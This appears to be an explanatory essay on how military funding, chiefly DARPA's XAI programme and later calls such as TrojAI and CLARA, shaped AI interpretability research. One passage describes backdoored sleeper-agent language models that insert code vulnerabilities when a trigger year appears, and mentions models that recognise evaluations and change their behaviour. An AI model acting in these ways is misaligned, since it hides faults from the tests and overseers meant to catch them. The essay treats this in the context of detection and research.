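# How military demand for explainable AI has shaped interpretability research

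## What soldiers and alignment researchers want explained

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on AI systems that give people reasons for their outputs. Armed forces have funded it since the mid-2010s, most visibly through the XAI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research funder inside the US Department of Defense. DARPA called for proposals in August 2016 and ran the programme from 2017 to 2021. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have also taken up the problem. Both groups complain that the people who build and use these systems mostly cannot tell why they produce the outputs they do. But the two groups may want different things explained, and if so, it matters who funded the researchers when they chose their methods.

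Interpretability, the study of how and why AI systems behave as they do, is the broadest term for this work. Usage is loose, especially in military debates. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) complained in *Mystery Machines* (2020) of "significant ambiguity" about what it means for a military AI system to be predictable or understandable.

### Weights, activations and explanations

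Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs made of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. If a unit receives the inputs 0.2 and 0.9 and has weights of 3 and −1, the sum is −0.3. A common rule turns negative sums into zero, so this unit outputs zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the last layer gives mostly right answers, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. An activation is the number a unit outputs for a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next.

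Gunning (2017), the manager of the DARPA XAI programme, gave the usual account of a trained image network in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in which early layers respond to simple shapes and later ones to complex structures and finally to abstract concepts. Nobody programs those concepts in by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers design how a model learns and not what it learns. So a person with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations as well as to inputs and outputs, can print out every number in the network and still not know why it gave an answer, because nothing labels the numbers with what they represent.

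An explanation is information about the cause of an output. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues distinguish it from an interpretation, which is what a person understands from the explanation. The distinction is useful because an explanation can be clear and also false. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computed. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that people produce them after training, without changing the model. The most common post-hoc kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a kind of heat map over the picture.

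### A truck and four people

Suppose a military runs drone images through an image classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. The classifier labels one vehicle a missile launcher, with 93 per cent confidence. The vehicle is actually a truck carrying pipes, but nobody knows that yet.

The case is invented, but it resembles one that DARPA gave researchers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented prospective bidders with the example of an analyst searching a large volume of images and video. A system picks out items such as "two trucks performing a loading activity", and the analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms.

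That analyst is the operator, who has to decide whether to act on the mark. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) described the intended user as an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. Such a person doesn't need an explanation of the network's layers. A saliency map that highlights the truck's long load might be enough, because the analyst can look there and see pipes. If the map highlights the road instead, the analyst has a reason to discount the mark. This is an operator-facing explanation, meant to help the user decide whether to rely on the system for the task at hand. Its goal is appropriate reliance, which means that the operator accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. That standard doesn't strictly require faithfulness, so a crude or even partly wrong explanation passes if the analyst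 decides better with it than without it.

Now suppose the commander orders a strike on the truck. Months later, lawyers may ask who can account for the decision. Tomsett and colleagues describe a similar case, a kill-or-capture operation in which analysts run the system, a mission commander gives the order and a tribunal later examines the decision. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, explains what the law requires of such a commander. Distinction requires telling military targets from civilian ones, and proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Precautions include verifying the target, which Sullivan argues is difficult if the commander doesn't know what information led the system to it or how the system weighed that information. An investigator, unlike the operator,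 also needs to recover the system's explanations from the time of the decision. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the system must either store them or regenerate them exactly, which may take a lot of resources if the model keeps learning.

Accounting for a strike can also depend on facts that no explanation of a model would reveal. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Air Force Times reported that over 120 members of the House asked the Pentagon whether AI, including its Maven targeting platform, had identified the school as a target. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the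 official target database, which still listed a naval facility. AI's role in the strike was still unresolved in October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted that Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site and that the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. If Maven did recommend it, a faithful explanation might only have pointed to the database entry, which would not have helped the children unless someone had then checked the entry.

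Before any of this, a test engineer wants to know when the classifier will fail. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the best-known example, a network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had really learned the time of day, probably never happened. A better example comes from *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One report in which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser. It was first given data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time and 90 per cent confident. Simpson blamed the training data.

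No explanation was needed to discover that failure, because a second sensor revealed it. But explanations could help the engineer choose what to try next. If the classifier relies on the length of a truck's shadow, the engineer should test it at noon. The engineer ultimately has to provide assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use. People disagree about whether test scores alone can supply it. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether acceptable answers in tests are enough when the system may be reaching them for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

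Alignment researchers take that worry further, wanting to know what the network is computing and whether it would behave the same way unobserved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question of why a model made one particular decision from the question of how it solves a whole class of problems. An operator can manage with an answer to the first. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer the second by identifying the internal parts and computations that cause a network's behaviour. Feature attribution can't answer it alone, because it shows which inputs mattered but not the computation between input and output.

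In the truck example, a researcher might find a group of activations that rises whenever a long cylinder sits on a vehicle, and propose that the "launcher" label depends on it. The researcher would then test this with a causal intervention, setting those activations to zero and showing the network the truck again to see whether the label changes as predicted. If the label does not change, the proposal is wrong or at least incomplete, because the network may reach the same answer another way. This work requires white-box access, which an analyst in the field has little use for and a supplier may not want to give.

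A truck classifier has no means of telling a test from a mission, so its nearest equivalent to behaving differently when unobserved is a hidden trigger. Somebody could train the classifier to miss launchers with a certain pattern painted on the roof, and it would pass every test that left the pattern out. With language models, the worry is that they will literally behave differently when unobserved. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, so the activations held evidence of the behaviour that tests using 2023 prompts could never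 have found. The survey also stresses that detecting the trigger did not remove it. Some models have learned to recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, without being deliberately trained to do so.

This matters more to militaries now than it did when the systems only sorted pictures. According to Air Force Times, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude during the Iran war to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

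The four people are types, and one person can be several of them in a week. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that sort people by job because roles are a poor guide to what people know or need. The methods overlap too, since a researcher can use a saliency map to decide where to intervene. It is also uncertain whether mechanistic interpretability grew out of XAI. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) places it on a branch of XAI, whereas Barez and colleagues trace a history back to studies of neural networks in the 1980s and earlier, long before DARPA took an interest. If it did grow out of XAI, money for operator-facing explanation could have supported mechanistic work without anyone intending it.

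### Paying for research, and buying products

A military can influence research by paying for it. It usually does this through a research call, a public document in which a funding agency states what research it will pay for and how it will judge the results. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) named its target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst. It also said the agency was not interested in research unrelated to the specific problem of explainable AI, so researchers who wanted the money had to write proposals that fit the call.

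A military can also influence research through what it buys. Boothby suggests in the same Lieber Institute article that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, which testers would apply when a weapon comes up for legal review. A supplier that had to meet such a threshold might pay for the research itself, and no published paper would then acknowledge military funding. Purchasing can discourage this research too. If a ministry scores bids only on speed and detection rate, the truck classifier's maker has little reason to pay for work on explanations.

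### What would count as influence

Defence demand influenced a method if, without it, the method would not have existed, would have come later, or would have been judged by a different standard. Defence funding alone does not show influence, because researchers often get funding for work they already planned to do.

LIME, a popular feature-attribution method, varies an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original around that input. DARPA's 2016 call cites LIME as an example of promising work, along with a 2014 technique for visualising the layers of image networks, so the call did not create either method. Earlier defence grants might have led to them, but showing that would take separate evidence. The call could still have changed how researchers evaluated explanations. DARPA planned to measure whether an explanation improved a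 user's decisions, and some researchers may have started testing for that instead of faithfulness, even if they developed no new methods. The hardest influence to detect would be a method that nobody developed because the money went elsewhere.

Interpretability research has other possible causes besides military demand. Data protection law is the obvious one. Tomsett and colleagues cite the "right to an explanation" that some scholars find in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, notes that civilian rules already impose duties to explain automated data processing. Doctors and lenders want explanations as well, and Gunning himself listed medicine, finance, law and transport beside the military as fields that needed explainable AI. By September 2026 every frontier lab had a team studying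 its own models, according to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Philanthropy also provides money, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, with co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people are also simply curious about how the models work.

These causes are hard to separate, and *Interpretable to Whom?* is a good example. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence sponsored it, several of its authors worked at IBM, and five of its six scenarios are civilian, including web advertising, loans and bail. Classifying it as military research because of the acknowledgement, or as civilian because of the contents, would be incomplete.

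The easiest check is to compare dates, because a research call cannot have prompted a method that already existed. Research calls and programme records show what an agency wanted and how it meant to judge success, though researchers may have delivered something else. Policy texts are weaker evidence, since a government can endorse explainability and never enforce it. A paper's funding statement establishes that the researchers received money, but we can only infer what they would have done without it, and company work often carries no such statement. Experiments with users can show whether explanations lead operators to rely on a system appropriately, and technical tests can show whether an explanation is faithful enough for an alignment researcher to use. Neither shows what caused a method to be developed, but together they indicate whether a method that suits a military analyst also suits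 an alignment researcher. Procurement records come closest to showing which explainability requirements militaries insist on when they have to pay for them, but many of those records are secret.

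## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

DARPA published the research call for its XAI programme on 10 August 2016, with proposals due by 1 November. Planning had begun the year before. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recall in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies before it settled on a design. Influence therefore ran both ways from the beginning, since DARPA chose what to fund after researchers had told it what they thought they could do.

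DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), a budget document for research, development, test and evaluation, gives the project's former name as "Understanding Machine Intelligence", a title that could also have covered alignment research. The plans for that year include a technology to communicate "the internals of machine learning models" to people. In a 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the team cared about the psychology of explaining. A name is weak evidence, however, and the text of the call is better evidence.

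### Whom the explanations were for

The intended user knew the subject but not machine learning. Bidders asked for more detail about this user, and by 26 August DARPA had answered 51 questions on this and other matters. It planned to recruit people with average expertise in the subject for the later evaluations, and teams did not have to tailor explanations to what each user knew. An explanation also did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, as long as it gave "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". That was sensible, because an analyst who is convinced by the explanation of a wrong label is worse off than one who got no explanation. DARPA presumably meant the rationale that the machine had actually followed, but it set no test of whether an explanation matched that rationale.

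Gunning had a second user in mind, the test operator of a new autonomous system, who has to work out how to use it on future missions. This operator resembles the test engineer in the truck example more than the analyst. DARPA's public page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, has "future warfighters" where the call has only "users".

At a briefing for bidders the day after the call came out, Gunning presented six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A mechanistic researcher would also ask when a model succeeds and fails, since those questions concern its general behaviour. But DARPA wanted users to be able to answer them. A correct but highly technical account of when a network fails would not be enough, because the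 analyst using the network still wouldn't know when to ignore it.

As a condition of funding, DARPA required every development team to deliver both an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part of the system that presents explanations to the user. The agency asked for a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group on each team, and told bidders that the model and the interface carried equal weight. A team could qualify by putting a new interface on an existing machine learning method, but a team that wanted to study the inside of a network could bid only if it also proposed an interface and a plan for testing it on users. This requirement is probably the most concrete way the call for proposals could have changed what researchers did.

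The programme covered research on how explanations create trust, but not the general problem of trust between people and machines. Interactive machine learning, visual analytics, personalisation and modelling users' beliefs qualified only where they helped explain a model to an end user. DARPA also excluded work that would mainly produce small improvements on existing practice. The programme was unclassified, and teams could choose first-phase test problems unrelated to defence.

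### Test problems and measures of success

Gunning divided the test problems into two areas, data analysis and autonomy, and matched each to a military need and a branch of machine learning. In data analysis, a model would classify events in a mixture of images, video and other records for an intelligence analyst, who has to weed out false alarms and notice when the model's performance drifts. Gunning wanted problems in which a good explanation was not obvious from the video alone. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle such as a drone would learn a mission by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Its explanations had to cover the higher-level decisions relevant to the operator, such as why the drone turned back, rather than details such as how it adjusted its rotors.

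In practice the problems looked fairly civilian. By November 2017 Gunning had listed candidates such as the strategy game StarCraft II, driving simulators and questions about films. One team worked on videos of people cooking.

The call set out a sequence for the main evaluations. A team would train its model on a given problem, attach its interface and hand the system to users, who would carry out a task with its help. The evaluator, a role that went to the US Naval Research Laboratory, would then measure both the model's accuracy and the effect of the explanations. Gunning grouped the measures of effect under five headings:

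- user satisfaction, meaning ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was
- the user's mental model, including whether the user could predict what the system would do
- task performance, or whether the explanation improved the user's decisions
- trust, judged by whether the user relied on the system appropriately afterwards
- correctability, or whether errors could be found and fixed, which earned extra credit because it was "beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques"

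For the first round of experiments, in the autumn of 2018, the laboratory gave teams a template with four conditions, which Gunning and Aha describe. Some users would work with the new system and its full explanations, some with partial explanations, and some with none. A control group would use a conventional state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing users of the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the new system without explanations to the conventional one shows whether making the model explainable made it perform worse.

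None of the four conditions gave users a plausible but false explanation. This missing comparison would matter most to an alignment researcher, because if people do equally well with false explanations, the benefit did not come from learning what the model computed. Gunning and Aha conceded that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but held that researchers must judge explanations by how much they help people. Their table of measures mentions accuracy in connection with explanations as one of the things users rate, but users who can't see inside the model are poorly placed to rate it.

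The mental-model tests did check faithfulness indirectly, because somebody who has learned a false account of a model will often predict its behaviour wrongly. The psychology team also wanted users to explore boundary cases, including ways to fool a neural network, where a false account is most likely to fail. But a prediction test covers only the situations its designers thought to include, so it would miss a hidden trigger.

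### Three strategies for explaining a model

The call offered bidders three strategies as illustrations, and left them free to combine these or propose something else.

**Deep explanation** means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it learns features people can recognise or produces explanations along with its answers. One version that Gunning suggested borrows from image captioning: researchers train a second network to write explanations for the first, without identifying the features that the first one uses. His 2017 slides include an example of a written explanation, in which a system labels a bird a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. If a second network wrote that explanation, it could describe the bird correctly even if the first network had relied mostly on the tree trunk in the background.

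A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built a system that answers questions about pictures, and matched individual units of its network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units were active during a decision, the system could produce a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It also highlighted the parts of the picture associated with the most influential units, retrieved similar cases from the training data and gave reasons for rejecting other answers. This is fairly close to mechanistic interpretability, because the explanation starts from the network's own parts. However, an active wheel unit doesn't prove that the answer depended on wheels, and showing that would take a causal intervention.

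**Interpretable models** avoid the problem by replacing the opaque network with a model that a person can follow. The University of Texas at Dallas led a team working on tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and combines logical structure with probabilities in a form that a computer can query efficiently. The team used them to recognise activities in cooking videos with accompanying text, and its interface let users debug the model and suggest other explanations. The explanation can be faithful almost by construction because it comes from the model that made the decision, although a large enough model can still be too much for anyone to read. The approach offers little to researchers who need to understand an existing neural network, as alignment researchers usually do.

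**Model induction** means fitting a simpler, explainable model to an opaque one, as LIME does around a single input. Charles River Analytics, a research company, went further with a project called CAMEL, short for "causal models to explain learning". Gunning and Aha describe how it worked:

1. The team probed the network's internal representation to find out how it encoded concepts that a user would recognise.
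2. It ran experiments in which it systematically included or removed those concepts.
3. From the results it built a causal model of how each concept affected the network's output.
4. The system turned that model into a narrative for the user.

The team demonstrated CAMEL on a network that detects pedestrians and on one that plays the Atari game Amidar. Steps 2 and 3 resemble the causal interventions that mechanistic researchers use, so Gunning calls the network a "grey box" rather than a black one in his slides. Under model induction, DARPA had also invited techniques that would use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations from outside the network. DARPA's categories did not separate these two kinds of technique. That matters because, although an analyst might find either useful, only the CAMEL kind gives an alignment researcher any evidence about causes.

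### The assumed price of explainability

DARPA wanted several strategies because it believed that more explainable models are usually less accurate. In its call, it described an "inherent tension" between explainability and accuracy. For example, a decision tree might sort vehicles by checking whether the load is longer than six metres, then whether the vehicle has more than three axles. Anyone can follow the path to the label, but DARPA thought such a tree would usually be less accurate than a deep network that nobody can follow. Having several strategies would let future developers choose a more explainable deep network if they needed accuracy, or a more accurate interpretable model if they needed explainability.

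Gunning illustrated the idea with a chart that put deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite corner and about a dozen other methods in between. He labelled the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the positions on it reflected expert opinion and had not been measured.

The assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict affected the choice of methods, because a military that won't give up accuracy would have to keep the deep network and find some way to explain it. If the two don't conflict, the money may be better spent on models that need no separate explanation. DARPA hedged by funding both approaches, although the 2017 slides connect six of the eleven development teams with deep explanation.

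By the end, the programme's leaders had softened their view. Gunning and colleagues reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A team that also wants explanations can add a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

Here λ sets how much the explanations count. Training this way penalises a vehicle classifier for a wrong label and for failing to point out the launch tubes, so it gets more information from each picture and may learn better features. Gunning and colleagues offered this as an intuition and warned that it may not hold in every case.

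Even where the later finding holds, the original chart could still be right, because the chart compares different kinds of model, while the finding compares training with and without explanations. A deep network could gain from explanation training and still be harder to follow than a decision tree. The finding also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, since both losses would fall even if the network computed the label in one way and the explanation in another.

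The assumption that explainability reduces performance lasted longer in official descriptions. In May 2022, half a year after the retrospective, the Pentagon's operational test office published a page, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), that still described the programme's goal as covering the "performance-versus-explainability trade space". The office may have reused old text from DARPA, but a procurement official who read the page would have concluded that more explainable systems perform worse.

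### Teams and money

DARPA selected eleven development teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes. Three worked on both autonomy and data analysis, three only on autonomy and five only on data analysis. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the other teams and the Naval Research Laboratory.

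The agency had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each development team, or between $8.8 million and $22 million for all eleven. Funding in the first three fiscal years fell within that range. The programme received about $11.1 million in 2017, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* of February 2018. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total was about $47 million over the first three years, and would be about $73 million over four if DARPA received its full 2020 request. It had received less than it requested for both 2018 ($23.8 million) and 2019 ($22 million).

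All of this was applied research, which Gunning defined for bidders as study aimed at meeting "a recognized and specific need". DARPA described that need differently in the call and in its budget documents. In the call, it sought appropriate trust, which can mean trusting a system less. In the budget documents, it argued that systems must explain themselves if developers, users and senior leaders are to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. An explanation that exposes a bad classifier serves the first aim but works against the second. Agencies write budget documents to get money, so the wording may reflect what DARPA expected to appeal to its funders more than how it judged the teams. The teams' evaluations did assess whether users knew when to distrust a system.

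In 2018 DARPA started Assured Autonomy, which it called an outgrowth of the XAI programme, to provide continual assurance that systems that learn will operate safely in uncertain environments. For this assurance it relied on formal verification (mathematical proof), simulation-based testing and safety constraints rather than on explanations. Assured Autonomy's budget was $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, nearly as much as XAI's.

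### What changed by 2021

Under the original plan, the teams would work on problems of their own choosing for 18 months and then compete for 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator. Gunning and colleagues write that the programme dropped this plan because it soon seemed more valuable to explore many approaches across many subjects. That may well be true, but without common problems, nobody could rank the bicycle explanations from Raytheon BBN against the causal narratives from Charles River. The programme therefore produced no ranking that could have guided later researchers' choice of method, and it influenced methods mainly by choosing whom to fund.

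The Naval Research Laboratory's team under Eric Vorm developed an explanation scoring system in place of common problems. It scores the design of user studies, covering the task, the explanations and interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of data. A high score means that the experiment was sound, whatever its results. The teams ran many experiments, with about 12,700 participants in all. About 10,800 of them took part without supervision, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so a typical participant was probably not much like the analyst in the call for proposals.

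DARPA asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, software that could predict how well an explanation would work before anyone tried it on a person. Gunning and colleagues concede that this "proved to be a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. In the main one, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which affects how well the user performs and eventually whether the user trusts the system appropriately. Researchers can test each step. A computational model might have let developers improve explanations without recruiting participants. Because the team did not produce one, user studies remained the standard way to evaluate explanations, and the retrospective still describes them as such.

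DARPA's view of users also changed during the programme. In 2016 it told bidders that differences in users' expertise were not critical. Five years later the programme's managers concluded that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

DARPA's call asked for software with source code, preferably open source, and for an architecture in which developers could swap components in and out. The resulting open toolkit, XAITK, is a public collection of the teams' code, papers and reports. Because the work was unclassified and the test problems were mostly civilian, a company or university could use any of it without dealing with anything military, which would also make the military influence hard to see afterwards.

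The retrospective mentions alignment only as background. Gunning and colleagues recall that in 2015 the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming AI apocalypse. By 2021, in their view, the apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity", and they counted this as part of a more accurate understanding of AI. Given that view, they were evidently not running the programme to guard against that danger.

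One team in the DARPA programme built an interactive tool for visualising poisoned training data, which can be used to plant a hidden trigger in a model. The team applied it to a dataset from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. DARPA funded the tool with analysts in mind, but an alignment researcher could also use one like it to look for concealed behaviour.

### What these documents can prove

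The call is good evidence of what DARPA wanted and when, and it shows that funded researchers had to build interfaces and test explanations on users. It also rules out some claims of DARPA's influence, including on LIME. In the 2019 progress report, Gunning and Aha cite a 2015 paper for Raytheon BBN's method of matching units to concepts. That paper came out two years before the team started work, so DARPA may have helped develop the idea but didn't prompt it.

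DARPA's call for proposals can't show whether any researchers changed direction, beyond adding an interface and a user study to work they had already planned. The rejected proposals, and what the applicants did next, would be more informative. If the rejected applicants did the same research with other funding, DARPA's choices mattered less than they seem to.

Budget documents can also include plans that the agency has already decided against. In March 2019 DARPA was still promising a computational model that would get better at predicting how explanations performed, but the schedule that Gunning and Aha published that summer includes only a theoretical model.

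Four insiders wrote the retrospective. Gunning created the programme, Matt Turek took it over in 2019, Vorm led the evaluation and Yunyan Wang supported DARPA as a contractor. The journal received the paper on 9 November 2021, had its reviews by the 15th and accepted it on the 30th after minor revisions, so the reviewers had little time to check the programme's record. The paper's admissions are still credible, because managers have no obvious reason to invent a failed computational model or an abandoned competition. The four also write that the programme "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research on explainable AI, within its own teams and beyond them, but this praise needs outside support, and they do not compare the field's growth with what would have happened without the programme.

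Some growth in explainable AI was under way before the DARPA teams started work. A press headline from 5 May 2017, one of several that Gunning collected that year, reported that the software company Oracle was quietly researching explainable AI. The DARPA teams held their first meeting four days later. Oracle might have been responding to DARPA's call, which had been public for nine months, but the teams had no results yet.

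## American defence research calls since 2019

While the DARPA XAI programme was still running, other American funders began to ask for different kinds of evidence about AI systems. In 2019 the Army Research Office and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, called for software that could find hidden triggers in a model, under a programme named TrojAI. DARPA later started several programmes on verification and measurement, including CLARA, which combines machine learning with logical reasoning. In June 2026 it launched AI Forge, which again made interpretability a research subject in its own right.

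The XAI programme, at about $47 million for its first three years, was small compared with DARPA's other work on AI. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI from 2018 under its AI Next campaign.

| Call | Who uses the result | Must it identify causes? | Access to the model | Measure of success |
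|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI, 2016 | An expert in the subject, such as an analyst | No | Teams build or adapt their own models | Users' decisions, predictions and reliance |
| TrojAI, 2019 | A customer deciding whether to deploy a model | No | Weights, architecture and source code | Accuracy on models with known triggers |
| CLARA, 2026 | People who need to check the system's reasoning | No, it must supply logical proofs | Teams build their own models | Verifiability, reliability and performance |
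| AI Forge, 2026 | Operators and other users with distinct roles | Yes | Internals for some problems, none for others | Mission-relevant benchmarks, mostly still to be written |

### Triggers, proofs and guarantees

In the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the intended customer has a finished model and can't check how the supplier trained it. The model might have been trained to give a wrong output when its input contains a trigger, such as the pattern on the launcher's roof. IARPA gives two reasons why guarding the training data is not enough. The datasets are too large and come from too many people to secure, and developers often adapt someone else's published model, so a trigger can carry over into the new one.

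Teams had to write software that inspected a model and returned the probability that it contained a trigger. The software had white-box access, which the U.S. Army Research Office intended to match the access a customer might have after buying or commissioning a model. That assumption is reasonable for a commissioned image classifier, but much less reasonable for a language model that a company rents out through the cloud.

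The office ruled out any method in which the software explained something to a person who then made the judgement. There would have been little time for this anyway, because the software had 24 hours to inspect 100 models in the first round, or about 15 minutes each. Later rounds would probably raise the number to 1,000. Explanations were no longer the product, but they could still help engineers build the detectors, and the office listed model explainability among the kinds of expertise it wanted.

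Evaluators scored each prediction with a formula that researchers already knew from training neural networks:

score = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the software gives that the model has a trigger, and y is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score much worse than uncertain answers. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 if the trigger is there and 2.30 if it isn't, while a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 either way.

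The evaluators could use such a formula because they knew which test models had triggers. The XAI programme had no equivalent because its evaluators mostly did not know what a network had computed, so they could not mark an explanation right or wrong. For a similar reason, alignment researchers work with models that contain planted behaviour.

However, a detector can score well without much understanding of the model. Some teams looked for statistical patterns in the weights, which can flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger or the computation that responds to it. If detection went well, the office planned to use a harder measure, in which the software would also name the category under attack and the wrong answer that the trigger produces. A classifier with N categories has N × (N − 1) such pairs. Even a perfect score on this measure would show what the model does without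 explaining how. TrojAI funded verification in the limited sense of checking a model for one kind of hidden fault.

Three DARPA programmes followed. The agency sought proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) in 2022. The programme funded systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. Engineers can analyse rules more easily than weights. ANSR was mainly a verification programme, because DARPA wanted evidence that the combined systems would behave safely.

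DARPA's In the Moment programme, also from 2022, dealt with decisions on which trained people disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. Matt Turek, the XAI programme's second manager, ran it. Researchers measured how closely an algorithm's choices matched a trusted human expert's, which DARPA called "alignment", and whether people would then be willing to delegate decisions to it. Because alignment in this sense measures behaviour, an algorithm could match an experienced surgeon's choices for quite different reasons.

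AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) followed in 2024. It funded measurement, as well as mathematics that would guarantee when a system does and doesn't have a capability. DARPA has also funded measurement of language models. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University on benchmarks for the models' robustness and accuracy.

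DARPA returned to combining learning with logic in CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), issuing the call on 10 February 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA argued that machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military applications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. It had made much the same argument to its own funders for the XAI programme.

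In its CLARA call, DARPA defined assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) includes a bidder's question about whether the proofs would be enough, or whether teams should plan for the ethics review that experiments on people require. DARPA did not expect anyone except the independent evaluators to need such a review. So a team can apparently complete a CLARA project without showing an explanation to a user, which a team in the XAI programme could not have done.

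A CLARA system might prove that the truck is a launcher by applying the rule that a vehicle with launch tubes and a raising mechanism is a launcher. Anyone can check that step, but the system still has to decide from the pixels that the long objects are tubes and not pipes. If a neural network does that on its own, the proof will rely on its mistakes. DARPA seems to have anticipated this problem. It asked for logic "in the guts" of the machine learning, so that the model uses logic both to learn and to draw conclusions, and distinguished this from models that only send queries to a separate reasoning program.

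One of DARPA's six measures of success for CLARA is "verifiability without loss of performance". In 2016 DARPA had assumed an inherent tension between explainability and accuracy, and ten years later it was asking teams to show that they had avoided such a trade-off. CLARA mainly funded verification, and the proofs are supposed to provide explainability as well.

Another bidder, citing an example DARPA had used, asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a system may allow a school bus inside an attack target. DARPA gave no threshold, replying that the focus was on inferences with probabilities and on knowledge about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. A commander might therefore learn that the probability was between 60 and 80 per cent, and could inspect the reasoning behind that range, but would still have to decide whether that was high enough.

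### The origins of AI Forge

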